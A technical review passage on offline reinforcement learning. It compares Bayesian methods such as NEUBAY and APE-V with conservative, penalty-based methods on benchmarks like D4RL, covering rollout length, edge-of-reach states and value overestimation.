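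The error at each state and action is the total variation distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The conservative coefficient is the largest ratio over all environments in the uncertainty set. The Bayesian coefficient averages the numerator and the denominator separately over the posterior, then divides. A ratio of averages cannot exceed the largest individual ratio, so the Bayesian coefficient is never larger than the conservative one when both cover the same environments.

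The Bayesian coefficient can be much lower than the conservative one. Suppose one environment has an error of 0.02 where the policy goes and 0.01 on the dataset, a ratio of 2. A second environment matches the true one exactly on the dataset but has an error of 0.5 where the policy goes, so its ratio is infinite, and so is the conservative coefficient. If the posterior gives the second environment a probability of 1%, the Bayesian coefficient is only (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5)/(0.99 × 0.01), or about 2.5.

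Ni and colleagues use these coefficients to prove that there are datasets on which the Bayes-optimal policy beats the worst-case one in the true environment by a definite margin, with at least some fixed probability. Their construction is again a two-armed bandit, in which the better arm rarely appears in the data. The margin depends on how far the conservative coefficient exceeds the Bayesian one, and it shrinks as the dataset grows. The Bayesian bound also requires the data to cover both the best policy and the policy that the Bayesian agent chooses, since an agent willing to go beyond what the data covers well can misjudge the results. Because the proof constructs a favourable case, it gives no estimate of how often real datasets resemble that case.

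## Whether values stay under control without a penalty

Even with the right posterior, a Bayesian agent's Q-network can overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. Conservative methods use a penalty to lower these estimates, so their supporters can object that removing it will bring overestimation back.

Good evidence supports this objection. Plain SAC, which has no penalty, scored near zero on several D4RL datasets. Ni and colleagues note that MBPO, a model-based algorithm that trains on short rollouts without a penalty, does worse offline than MOPO, which adds one. The exceptions they list mostly involve very large or varied datasets, such as 50 million steps from an Atari agent's own training. Such datasets cover most useful actions, which hospital or factory records rarely do.

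### Safeguards in earlier Bayesian methods

Most researchers who applied Bayesian ideas to offline reinforcement learning kept some pessimism. For example, APE-V, the adaptive algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues, trains its ensemble of Q-networks with SAC-N's pessimistic rule.

MAPLE (2021) is closer to the epistemic POMDP. It trains a policy with memory on rollouts from an ensemble of world models, so the policy can learn to adapt to whichever model it is in. But it subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the imagined rewards, limits rollouts to 20 steps, and ends them early if the state leaves a preset range.

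CBOP (2023) builds its training targets by simulating several steps ahead in its models and computing one target for each number of steps before bootstrapping. It weights these targets using a posterior over the models, then lowers the result to allow for uncertainty.

BA-MCTS (2026) searches a tree of simulated futures, much as BAMCP does, and uses the results to improve its policy. It also penalises uncertainty.

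MoDAP (2024) has no penalty. Like MAPLE, it trains a policy with memory on short rollouts from an ensemble of world models, but it keeps retraining the models while the policy learns so that they stay different from one another. Ni and colleagues point out that this departs from the Bayesian objective, which averages over a posterior that stays fixed during policy learning. If the models change to preserve their diversity, their average no longer reflects only the prior and the data.

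These choices suggest that the designers did not expect an unpenalised average over fixed models to work. However, MAPLE and MoDAP also used short rollouts, as most conservative model-based methods do, and short rollouts themselves cause overestimation.

### Failure with a perfect model

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens to penalised methods when their world models improve. They took the extreme case of generating rollouts with the simulator's true dynamics, but kept them short. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE become zero, and in this set-up the three methods reduce to the same unpenalised algorithm. If model error were the only problem, that algorithm should perform very well.

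The next table compares MOBILE run on a learned model, the unpenalised algorithm run on the true dynamics, and RAVL, which Sims and colleagues designed to fix the failure.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | No penalty, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 109.3 |
| hopper-medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
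| hopper-medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| walker2d-medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |

Performance stayed fairly good on HalfCheetah but collapsed on most Hopper and Walker2d datasets. There was no model error, so the collapse must have had another cause.

Sims and colleagues traced the failure to what they call edge-of-reach states. In a deterministic environment with rollouts of *k* steps, a state is edge-of-reach if some policy can reach it on step *k* but no policy can reach it earlier. In the city example, suppose every imagined trip starts on the main road and lasts five blocks. A corner five blocks from the main road can only be the last stop of a trip. The agent uses its estimate of that corner's value to train its estimate for the previous corner. But no imagined trip continues from the last corner, so the agent never gets a training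 target for it and can go on overrating it.

A world model lets the agent try actions that aren't in the dataset, which removes the original cause of extrapolation error in the states that rollouts pass through. Short rollouts bring the problem back in the states where they stop. The policy moves towards whatever the value network overestimates, so it also starts to visit those states more often.

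The rewards in walker2d-medium-expert also support this account. The unpenalised algorithm's Q-values grew past 10 billion there. With γ = 0.99, a constant reward has a discounted sum of 100 times its size, so Q-values this large would require the learned model to predict rewards of about 100 million per step. The rewards the agent collected in the model averaged 3.96, the same as in the true environment.

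The other check used a simple problem in which an agent moves around a plane. Episodes lasted 30 steps, but rollouts lasted only 10 and again used the true dynamics. The policy improved at first, then began to head for places where it had no training, and eventually ignored the reward entirely. When Sims and colleagues supplied the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states used in training, the agent learned successfully.

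The practical remedy, RAVL, trains an ensemble of Q-networks and uses their lowest estimate in the target, as SAC-N and EDAC do. The estimates differ most at states whose values are never updated in training, so taking the minimum lowers the values of those states. The method is still pessimistic, but about values instead of the world model.

The experiment partly supports the conservative objection, since an algorithm with short rollouts and no penalty did fail. But it also suggests that penalties on model uncertainty worked for a different reason than their designers gave. Uncertainty tends to be higher far from the dataset, which is also where short rollouts tend to end. MOPO's penalty correlated only moderately with the disagreement among RAVL's Q-networks, with coefficients of 0.27 to 0.49 on three datasets. Sims and colleagues caution that the world models for these benchmarks are unusually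 accurate, so model error may matter more elsewhere.

### The effect of a longer rollout

RAVL keeps the short rollouts and lowers the values at their ends. Ni and colleagues instead lengthen the rollouts, so the values at their ends matter less. To support this, they extend the error analysis of Sims and colleagues to policies with memory.

Take one world model and one policy, both deterministic, and imagine a rollout of *H* steps from a recorded history. Let ε be the error in the estimated value at the point where the rollout stops. Training works backward from there. One step before the end, the target is the imagined reward plus γ times the value at the end, so it inherits an error of γε. The network may also miss its target by some amount δ₁. If ξ_j is the total error *j* steps before the end, then

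$$\xi_j \le \delta_j + \gamma\,\xi_{j-1}, \qquad \xi_0 = \varepsilon$$

Applying this *H* times gives the error at the start of the rollout:

$$\xi_H \le \sum_{j=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-j}\,\delta_j + \gamma^H \varepsilon$$

The last term, the bootstrapped error, shrinks exponentially with the length of the rollout. With γ = 0.99, γ⁵ is 0.951 and γ³⁰⁰ is 0.049. An overestimate of 100 at the end of the rollout therefore contributes up to 95.1 at the start if the rollout has 5 steps, but only up to 4.9 if it has 300.

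The difference may be larger in practice because ε does not stay fixed. The same network estimates values at the start and end of a rollout, so raising one tends to raise the other. Suppose that each unit of error at the start adds 1.1 units at the end in the next round of training. With 5-step rollouts, each round multiplies the error by 1.1 × 0.951, or about 1.046, so it grows about 90-fold after 100 rounds. With 300-step rollouts, each round multiplies the error by about 0.054, so it quickly disappears. This example is simplified, but it shows how a modest change in rollout length could determine whether values stay stable or explode.

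The bound measures error relative to the policy's value in the world model, not in the real environment. If the model overstates every reward by 0.1, a 5-step rollout adds about 0.5 to the estimated return, and a 300-step rollout adds about 9.5. Lengthening the rollout replaces error from the Q-network with error from the world model, which is worthwhile only if the model remains fairly accurate. Longer rollouts also help mainly the states near their start. A state 5 steps before the end still receives 95% of ε, unless similar states appear earlier in other rollouts.

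### How NEUBAY works

NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", is the algorithm that Ni and colleagues built around long rollouts. It has four main steps:

1. Train 128 world models on the dataset, and keep the 100 that best predict a held-out sample.
2. Choose a random moment in a recorded episode, and feed the history up to that moment into the policy's memory.
3. Choose one world model, and let the policy act in it until the rollout ends.
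4. Train the policy and the Q-networks on the recorded history and its imagined continuation.

The last three steps repeat throughout training, with one rollout per model running in parallel.

Each rollout uses one model throughout because the Bayesian objective draws one environment per episode. Rollouts can start at any step of a recorded episode, since model errors would make later states hard to reach from the beginning. Starting midway also gives the policy a real history to adapt to.

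A rollout stops when it reaches the episode's time limit, when the environment's rule would end the episode (after a fall, for example), or when the models disagree about the current state and action by more than a threshold. Ni and colleagues give the algorithm the environment's rule, as earlier model-based methods do. The default threshold is the largest disagreement on any recorded step. If the episode ended by that rule, the future value is zero. If the rollout stopped because of the time limit or the threshold, the training target uses the Q-network's estimate of what would have followed.

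Earlier methods also used uncertainty to stop rollouts, but most set a low maximum length as well. MOPP, for example, allowed at most 16 steps, and TATU allowed 5. NEUBAY has no maximum below the episode length.

Long rollouts require world models whose errors do not explode. NEUBAY's models use layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a layer's outputs so that they have mean zero and variance one. A vector of *k* such numbers always has length √*k*. The model predicts the change in the state by multiplying this vector by a weight matrix *W*, after setting its negative entries to zero, so the predicted change in one step is at most √*k*‖*W*‖. Over *H* steps, the distance from the starting state is therefore at most

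$$\lVert \hat{s}_H - s_0 \rVert \le H\sqrt{k}\,\lVert W \rVert$$

where ŝ_H is the predicted state. Drift grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. By contrast, an error that grew by 10% per step would be more than two trillion times its original size after 300 steps. The bound keeps predictions from running off to infinity, but it doesn't make them accurate. A model could predict a walking robot when the real one had fallen and still satisfy it.

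The policy and the Q-networks each have a recurrent encoder that condenses the episode's history into a fixed-length vector. NEUBAY uses linear recurrent units because standard recurrent networks are poor at retaining information over hundreds of steps. The encoders learn much more slowly than the rest of the agent because a tiny change in their weights affects every step of the history, and over a long episode these effects can build up into a very different vector.

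Finally, NEUBAY balances recorded and imagined experience with a weight κ:

$$\text{loss} = \kappa \times (\text{average loss on real steps}) + (1-\kappa) \times (\text{average loss on imagined steps})$$

On one of the larger datasets, training the world models took about six hours per run on a single GPU, and training the agent took 4.4 hours. Running 100 rollouts together took about five seconds, so longer rollouts were not a serious computational burden.

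### What happens when rollouts stop sooner

Ni and colleagues tested whether long rollouts matter by lowering the disagreement threshold that ends a rollout. They set the threshold at the ζ quantile of the disagreements on recorded steps. At ζ = 1.0, it is the largest recorded disagreement, and at ζ = 0.9, a tenth of the recorded steps exceed it. If imagined steps exceeded the threshold independently and as often as recorded ones, rollouts would last an average of 1,000 steps at ζ = 0.999, 100 at 0.99 and 10 at 0.9. In the experiments, ζ = 0.9 gave rollouts of roughly 1 to 10 steps, similar to the fixed lengths in earlier methods.

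| Benchmark | ζ = 1.0 | ζ = 0.999 | ζ = 0.99 | ζ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

The Adroit and AntMaze rows leave out datasets on which NEUBAY scored about zero even with long rollouts. NEUBAY scored 5 or less on 16 of the 28 datasets at ζ = 0.9, on 6 at ζ = 0.99, and on none at ζ = 0.999.

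As the bound predicts, when performance collapsed, the average Q-value on the recorded steps rose far above the policy's actual return. HalfCheetah was again the least affected. On its medium-expert dataset, NEUBAY scored 109.4 with the highest threshold and 109.6 with the lowest, while on Walker2d's medium-expert dataset, lowering the threshold in the same way cut the score from 120.6 to 1.1. Sims and colleagues found a similar difference between the two robots with a perfect model and a policy without memory, which makes a common cause more likely.

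The ablation does not fully isolate the effect of rollout length. A lower threshold also keeps the agent out of less familiar regions, so it learns from a narrower range of imagined experience. The agents with shorter rollouts also used the settings that had worked best with long ones. Tuning them separately might have recovered some of the lost performance, but probably not enough to make up for a drop in score from 120 to 1.

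At the default threshold, rollouts were very long by the standards of the field. Across 21 of the 23 tasks with a 1,000-step limit, the 75th percentile of rollout length was typically between 64 and 512 steps, and the longest rollouts lasted between 256 and 1,000. γ^*H* is 0.53 at 64 steps but 0.006 at 512, so the protection against bootstrapping error varies a great deal between rollouts.

### Testing layer normalisation

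To test layer normalisation separately, Ni and colleagues trained ensembles of world models with and without it on six datasets. They evaluated each ensemble on three datasets of different quality, which gave 18 comparisons. In each comparison, they started 200 rollouts from recorded initial states, fed the models the recorded actions, and measured how far the predicted states deviated from the recorded ones.

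Without layer normalisation, the 95th-percentile error exploded in 16 of the 18 comparisons, and the median error exploded in 12. Neither error exploded in any comparison with layer normalisation. In one HalfCheetah example, the states predicted by the unnormalised models began to diverge after about ten steps. Models trained on narrower datasets generally failed sooner.

The stopping rule provides further protection. In the same HalfCheetah example, the ensemble's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the error of the next prediction, but the correlation was below 0.6 in 5 of the 18 comparisons. Ni and colleagues argue that a weak correlation matters less for NEUBAY than for a method with a penalty, because a penalty depends on the size of the uncertainty at every step, whereas NEUBAY only needs the largest errors to fall beyond the threshold.

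This experiment is a less demanding test of the models than policy training, because the actions came from recorded episodes. Policy training favours actions with high predicted returns, which may include actions whose results the models overestimate. The experiment shows that layer normalisation prevents runaway predictions, but not that the models remain accurate for 300 steps under a policy trained to maximise predicted returns.

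### How much conservatism remains

NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty, but several of its parts could have some of the same effects. The stopping rule is the clearest candidate. In their abstract, Ni and colleagues describe explicit conservatism as "penalizing out-of-dataset actions or restricting rollout horizons", and NEUBAY does restrict its rollouts, though less severely than other methods.

In the two-armed bandit, the threshold would equal the models' disagreement about the recorded arm, which is far below their disagreement about the unseen one. NEUBAY's stopping rule would therefore end every rollout at the first pull of the unseen arm. The agent would never practise a second pull, so its rollouts could not teach it to try the arm for a while before deciding. Ni and colleagues let the bandit rollouts run for all 100 pulls, so the experiment demonstrates the Bayesian principle but not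 the complete NEUBAY algorithm.

The restriction is less extreme for a simulated robot, because disagreement between the models usually rises gradually as actions move away from the recorded ones. NEUBAY can explore many unrecorded actions as long as the models' predictions agree about as well as they do on the least certain recorded step. Beyond that point, the agent has no imagined experience to learn from.

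MOReL penalises uncertain regions, so the policy learns to avoid them. NEUBAY instead stops the rollout there and uses the Q-network's estimate of the remaining value, which may be too high, too low or about right. Stopping keeps the policy from collecting fictitious rewards deep inside an uncertain region, but it doesn't deliberately lower the value of going there. It also isn't fully Bayesian, since the Bayesian objective would continue the rollout in every model and average the results.

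The weight on real data, κ, may also substitute for a penalty. Earlier conservative methods commonly set κ to 0.05. Ni and colleagues tried 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 on the twelve D4RL locomotion datasets, and the lowest value was best on only one of them. In AntMaze, they used 0.95 for every dataset on which the algorithm succeeded. They describe a large κ as a softened regulariser that keeps the agent from relying too much on the models. It does this by keeping the Q-values of recorded actions close to targets with real rewards and next states. Unlike CQL, it does not lower the values of other actions.

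Slow learning in the encoders also helps control values. On 7 of the 21 locomotion datasets, the best learning rate for the encoders was a hundredth or less of the rate for the rest of the agent. Ni and colleagues suggest that slower learning curbs overestimation and recommend reducing the encoders' learning rate if Q-values climb too high. They also recommend lowering the discount factor, which would shrink the bootstrapped term but give distant rewards less weight.

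NEUBAY's training targets are also somewhat pessimistic, because it trains ten Q-networks and uses the lower estimate from two picked at random. Ni and colleagues consider this a general remedy for overestimation, not explicit conservatism, and report that replacing it with standard SAC made only a secondary difference. But SAC usually takes the lower of two estimates too, so that comparison does not show what would happen without taking a minimum.

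The claim of "no explicit conservatism" is therefore accurate in the narrow sense that no part of NEUBAY deliberately lowers the value of an action because the dataset covers it poorly. But the algorithm still relies on staying where the data support its models, and two other settings that affect overestimation need tuning for each dataset. The truncation results show that this algorithm needs long rollouts, but not that long rollouts would control values without the other safeguards. Adding a small penalty barely changed the average D4RL score, which could mean either that a penalty is unnecessary or that the existing safeguards already provide most of its benefit.

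### Full-length rollouts with a penalty

If bootstrapping were the only reason for a penalty, full-episode rollouts should remove the need for one. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model for such rollouts. It is an "any-step" model, which can predict a state several steps ahead directly from an earlier state and the actions in between. This limits compounding error because the model builds on its own predictions less often.

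Lin and colleagues report that ADM-v2 was the first method to reach state-of-the-art scores on both D4RL and NeoRL with full-length rollouts. Other world models did worse on rollouts of that length because their errors accumulated. With γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000 steps, γ^H is about 0.00004, so the value estimate at the end of a rollout has almost no effect on the estimate at the start.

Yet ADM-v2 combines these rollouts with an uncertainty penalty. Ni and colleagues report that, in its sensitivity analysis, long rollouts helped most when the penalty was strong, and very long ones could hurt performance when it was weak. This suggests that penalties guard against two problems. One is bootstrapping from untrained states, which long rollouts can largely solve. The other is a policy that exploits errors in the world model, which long rollouts can make worse. To address the second problem, ADM-v2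 penalises uncertain steps, while NEUBAY ends the rollout.

*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park et al., 2026) addresses the same problem by staying close to recorded behaviour. Its method, MAC, learns to generate short sequences of actions like those in the dataset and selects from them instead of training a policy to maximise reward directly. On difficult tasks with up to 100 million recorded steps, MAC performed best among the offline model-based methods the paper compared, especially on long tasks. Long-range planning can therefore work with quite different amounts of conservatism.

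### An extension to several agents

*Bayesian Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Latent World Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the Bayesian objective, without a penalty, to teams of agents that share a reward but each see only part of the environment. The dataset contains the agents' observations, actions and rewards, but not the full state. A recurrent network infers a summary of the hidden state from the agents' combined histories. An ensemble of world models then predicts how this summary will change, the reward and what each agent will observe.

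For each imagined trajectory, the method draws one model from the ensemble, as NEUBAY does. It trains the agents with SAC to maximise their average discounted return over these models, and the objective contains no term for uncertainty. During training, the Q-network takes the inferred state and all agents' actions as input, but each agent's policy uses only that agent's history.

As the main safeguard, Xiong and colleagues try to improve the world models before policy learning begins. They add the recorded data in stages and retrain the ensemble after each stage. They stop when the ensemble's prediction loss on a fixed validation set no longer changes much, or when they run out of data. The models then stay fixed while the agents learn, unlike in MoDAP.

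They justify this with a bound on regret, the gap between the learned policy's return and the best possible return. Let *I* be the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true environment and the models in the posterior, measured where the data lie. Let *C* limit how much more often the relevant policies visit any situation than the dataset does. Then

$$\text{regret} \le 2R_{\max}\sqrt{1 - \exp\left(-\frac{C\,I}{1-\gamma}\right)}$$

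where *R*_max is a bound on returns. Better models reduce the limit on regret, but only if *C* is finite, so the data must still cover the situations that matter. The guarantee is also weak unless the models are extremely accurate. With *C* = 2, γ = 0.99 and a divergence of only 0.001, the regret could still be as large as 0.85*R*_max.

Xiong and colleagues tested the method on versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d in which several agents control the robot together. They compared it with behaviour cloning and two earlier multi-agent methods, and it scored highest on 8 of 12 datasets and second-highest on the other 4. On Hopper's random dataset, it scored 31.2, while the next-best method scored 17.0. On Walker2d's expert dataset, it scored 85.4, but behaviour cloning scored 106.0.

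These results show that an unpenalised Bayesian objective can work outside NEUBAY. They are weaker evidence of why values stayed under control, because the experiments compare returns and prediction errors but do not track Q-values or test the same method with a penalty. The baselines are also weaker than the best conservative methods for single agents.

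## Whether the gain comes from averaging or from adapting during deployment

NEUBAY differs from conservative methods in two ways. It trains for the average return over many models instead of the return in the worst one, and its policy can use the episode's history. Either change could explain its results, because a designer can make one without the other. For example, worst-case planning does not rule out memory. Uehara and Sun proved in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) that their worst-case algorithm competes with any policy the data cover, including policies that use history.

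The next table gives the average return under the posterior for all four combinations in three familiar examples. In the city example, the first block of the side street now reveals for certain whether the street is clear, and turning back gives a return of 4.

| Objective and policy | City drive | 100 pulls, one unseen arm | Corridor, 100 steps to each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, static | 6 | 50 | −5,000 or worse |
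| Average, static | 8 | 50 | −5,000 or worse |
| Worst case, with memory | 6 | 50 | −200 |
| Average, with memory | 8.8 | at least 60.2 | −200 |

How much of the gain comes from averaging and how much from memory depends on the problem, so a result from one benchmark may not carry over to another. In the city, averaging supplies 2 of the 2.8 points gained, while in the corridor, memory supplies the whole gain. On the slot machine, neither change helps alone, but together they add at least 10 points, so the gain can't sensibly be divided between them.

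### What averaging gives a static policy

Uehara and Sun turned to the posterior because searching for the worst model is computationally expensive. Their algorithm, PS-PO, starts with a policy that gives every action the same probability. In each round *t* it draws a fresh model *m*ₜ from the posterior and updates the policy by

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(\eta\, A_t(s,a)\big)$$

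Here *A*ₜ is the advantage, or how much better action *a* is in model *m*ₜ than the policy's usual behaviour, and η is a learning rate. The policy depends only on the current state, and the algorithm does not penalize uncertainty.

The protection comes from drawing a new model from the posterior in each round. In a single choice between actions A and C, suppose every model values A at 0.5, while half the models value C at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1. With η = 0.1, training for 1,000 rounds on one of the optimistic models would raise the odds of choosing C to more than 10¹⁷ to 1. With a new model in each round, the updates towards C and away from it roughly cancel, and the odds typically end between about 4 to 1 and 1 to 4. If the models instead valued C at 0.8 and 0, for an average of 0.4, redrawing the model each round would lower the odds of choosing C to about 1 to 22,000.

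A static policy trained on many models cannot exploit an error that only a few of them share. But PS-PO still optimizes the average value across models, so if the average for C were 0.6, the policy would switch to C even if the individual estimates varied widely.

Uehara and Sun call the effect "implicit pessimism", and their proof shows what they mean. It concerns a simpler algorithm, which draws one model *m* from the posterior and outputs the best policy for it, π\*(*m*). Let *m*\* be the true environment, and let *L*(π) be any lower limit on a policy's return that depends only on the dataset and holds for all policies at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Given the dataset, *m* and *m*\* have the same distribution, so *L* has the same average for π\*(*m*) as for π\*(*m*\*). With rewards between 0 and 1, it follows that

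$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*(m^*), m^*) - J(\pi^*(m), m^*)\big] \le \mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi^*(m^*), m^*) - L(\pi^*(m^*))\big] + \frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term on the right is the amount by which a pessimistic estimate would understate the value of the best policy. The same quantity limits the loss of explicitly pessimistic algorithms. The algorithm here never computes the lower limit *L*, but it still benefits from the tightest one that anyone could construct, and it has no coefficient to set.

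The bound also covers the static policy with the highest average return under the posterior, which by definition does at least as well on average as a policy built from a single sampled model. On the slot machine with 1,000 pulls of one arm, 10 of the other, and a uniform prior, the pessimistic rule earns about 0.11 less per pull on average than always pulling the better arm. The best policy for one sampled model earns about 0.05 less, and the arm with the highest posterior mean about 0.02 less.

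Uehara and Sun acknowledge that the guarantee holds only on average over the prior, not in the worst case. It also needs good coverage, because they turn the bound into a rate by averaging the best policy's concentrability over all the environments in the prior. If the dataset contains no pulls of one arm, and that arm is the best in half of those environments, the average is infinite and the bound is vacuous. Implicit pessimism therefore protects a static policy under much the same conditions as explicit pessimism does. It doesn't help the policy find out whether an unrecorded action is good, which requires adapting.

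### How APE-V adapts

Ghosh and colleagues built APE-V, an algorithm that makes the adaptation explicit, to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. They judged a posterior over environments too hard to learn accurately, so they approximated a posterior over value functions instead. The algorithm trains *n* Q-networks, each representing the value of the current policy in one possible environment.

A belief vector *b* gives each network a weight. The weights start at 1/*n* and always sum to 1. Bayes' rule would need the probability that each environment assigned to the latest step, which a Q-network does not supply. APE-V uses the temporal-difference error instead, which is the gap between a network's estimate before a step and the reward plus its discounted estimate afterwards:

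$$b'_k \propto b_k \exp\Big(-\big(Q_k(s,b,a) - r - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a'}[Q_k(s',b,a')]\big)^2\Big)$$

If two networks start with equal weight and their errors on one step are 1.5 and 0.1, the first network's weight drops from 50% to about 10%.

During training, APE-V draws a random belief *b* for each recorded step, computes the updated belief *b*′, and moves every *Q*ₖ(*s*, *b*, *a*) towards *r* + γ*Q*ₖ(*s*′, *b*′, *a*′). Because the target contains *b*′, an action's value can include the benefit of the information it brings. The policy also takes the belief as an input and learns to maximise the weighted average of the networks' values, Σ *b*ₖ*Q*ₖ(*s*, *b*, *a*). During deployment, the network parameters stay fixed and only *b* changes.

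The temporal-difference error is a rough substitute for a likelihood. If the designer halved all the rewards, the errors in the example would be 0.75 and 0.05, and the first network would keep a weight of about 36%, although the evidence would be the same. The error also measures whether a network's predictions are consistent with each other, not whether they are right. For example, a network that predicts zero everywhere has no error until a reward arrives.

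### Locked doors and new mazes

Ghosh and colleagues designed their first experiment so that the agent would still have something to learn during deployment. The agent has 50 steps to leave a room with four doors, only one of which is unlocked. A small photograph of an aeroplane, a car, a ship or a truck indicates which one. The agent trains on a limited set of pictures and then sees new ones, so it sometimes misreads the picture and heads for a locked door.

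The APE-V experiments compared several ways of using ensembles of five Q-networks trained with ordinary deep Q-learning. A conservative agent subtracted a multiple of the networks' standard deviation from their mean, and another agent used the plain mean. A third had networks trained in the same way as the averaging agent's, but updated its belief during deployment. The full APE-V agent also trained its networks to account for those updates.

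Full APE-V succeeded most often. The third agent came next and did much better than the agents that did not adapt. Comparing it with the averaging agent gives the paper's most informative result on averaging versus adapting, because the two were trained the same way and differed only in how they used evidence during the episode. The further gain from full APE-V shows that preparing for adaptation during training also helps. The full APE-V agent tended to try nearby doors first, which saved steps, while the third agent tried doors in order from most to least likely.

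Averaging worked well when most of the networks classified the picture correctly, and worse when most were wrong. The adaptive agent often succeeded even when only one network was right, because a failed attempt at a door lowered the weight of the networks that had selected that door.

The conservative agent did worse than a single network, often stopping before it had tried any door. For example, suppose one network assigns a value of 1 to going right and 0 to going up, a second network assigns the reverse, and both assign 0.4 to staying put. Going right and going up each have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting one standard deviation from each action's mean separately reduces both scores to 0 but leaves staying put at 0.4, so the agent stays where it is and is certain to fail.

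The room experiment favours adaptation about as strongly as any experiment could. A static agent that misreads the picture keeps trying the same door until time runs out, whereas an adaptive agent needs only a few steps to get nearly conclusive evidence that a door is wrong.

The second experiment used mazes from Procgen, a collection of games with automatically generated levels. The agent sees the whole maze from above and must guide a mouse to a piece of cheese within 500 steps. For each training maze, Ghosh and colleagues placed the mouse at every valid position and recorded what happened when it moved in each of the four directions. The data therefore covered the training mazes completely, and the agent was uncertain only about mazes it had never seen. The next table shows the share of new mazes solved, averaged over four training runs.

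| Agent | 200 training mazes | 1,000 training mazes |
|---|---|---|
| One Q-network | 24% ± 2 | 75% ± 3 |
| Conservative ensemble | 23% ± 2 | 75% ± 4 |
| APE-V | 31% ± 4 | 79% ± 4 |

All three agents solved between 92% and 97% of the mazes used for training, so the differences arise only where the agent is uncertain. APE-V's advantage is fairly clear with 200 training mazes. With 1,000, the advantage halves and the error ranges overlap, which would be expected if more data left less to learn during the episode. But the experiment didn't include an agent that only averages the ensemble, which had just two networks, so some of the gain could come from averaging.

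### Small gains on the robot benchmarks

APE-V used ordinary value learning on Locked Doors and Procgen, but on D4RL each member of its ensemble is a pessimistic SAC-N agent. APE-V is therefore partly conservative on D4RL, and SAC-N is the natural baseline there.

Ghosh and colleagues report that APE-V outscored SAC-N on four of the five datasets in their main results, by margins from 0.7 points on halfcheetah-medium-replay to 4.2 on walker2d-medium-replay. On the fifth, hopper-medium-replay, it scored 3.3 points lower. They describe the two methods as equivalent on random and medium-expert data, but APE-V scored 4.4 points lower on hopper-medium-expert and 6.0 lower on walker2d-medium-expert. Across all eleven datasets in their full results, SAC-N averages 73.3 and APE-V 72.7, so adaptation gave no overall improvement.

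Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement "relatively minor" and suggest that these datasets don't leave the agent with several distinct hypotheses to choose between. The make-up of the ensemble may also contribute. To make its members differ, they gave each SAC-N agent a different number of Q-networks, from 2 up to 10 for HalfCheetah, 20 for Walker2d and 500 for Hopper. An agent with more networks is more pessimistic, so the belief vector partly reflects which degree of pessimism fits the current episode. A shift in belief may therefore have little to do with which environment the robot is in.

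Another experiment tested adaptation directly on walker2d-medium by freezing the trained policy's belief, with all the weight on one ensemble member for the whole episode. The adaptive policy earned a higher average return than any of these frozen versions, so APE-V is not merely finding the best member and copying it. The experiment does not show that updating the belief beats averaging, because it did not include a frozen version with equal weights on all members, like the averaging agent in Locked Doors.

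### NEUBAY without its memory

The broadest evidence comes from an ablation of NEUBAY. Ni and colleagues removed only the recurrent encoders, so the policy and the Q-networks received just the current state. This produced a static policy trained to maximize average return over 100 world models, without a penalty. The Adroit and AntMaze averages again exclude the datasets on which the full algorithm scored about zero.

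| Benchmark | With history | Current state only |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12 datasets) | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 66.8 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 36.4 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 1.3 |

The gap on D4RL locomotion comes from one dataset, hopper-medium-replay, where removing memory lowered the score from 110.6 to 47.2. On the other eleven datasets, the static agent averages 78.4 and the agent with memory averages 77.4.

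Across D4RL and NeoRL, the results vary more by robot than by type of dataset. The agent with memory scored higher on all seven Hopper datasets, while the static agent scored higher on six of seven for HalfCheetah and five of seven for Walker2d. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. Of the three robots, Ni and colleagues fixed the strength of the bonus for random behaviour only for Hopper, because the full algorithm was sensitive to it. That setting may have suited the agent with memory better.

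The tuning also favoured the recurrent agent. For each D4RL locomotion dataset, Ni and colleagues chose the best of 15 combinations of settings for the recurrent agent, but the best of only three for the static agent, which has no encoder learning rate to tune. The best of 15 noisy results tends to be higher than the best of three, even if the settings make no difference. Memory therefore probably contributes little on the locomotion tasks, apart from Hopper.

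Averaging without memory can produce a strong policy. The static agent's 75.8 on D4RL is close to EDAC's 76.0 and above MOPO's 70.3, and its 66.8 on NeoRL is higher than most of the conservative methods that Ni and colleagues list. But these comparisons don't show that averaging is better than pessimism for a static policy, because the algorithms differ in many other ways. Among agents with memory, a moderate penalty lowered the NeoRL average to 59.8 but barely changed the D4RL average. Ni and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so they report no result for a static agent with a penalty, the combination most of the field uses.

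AntMaze looks like the opposite case. Removing memory lowered the score from 66.1 to 0 on the simplest maze and from 74.4 to 5.2 on its more varied version. Ni and colleagues explain that the agent is very uncertain about the maze's layout and has to gather information over time, while in locomotion a single observation may be enough to tell which world model it is in.

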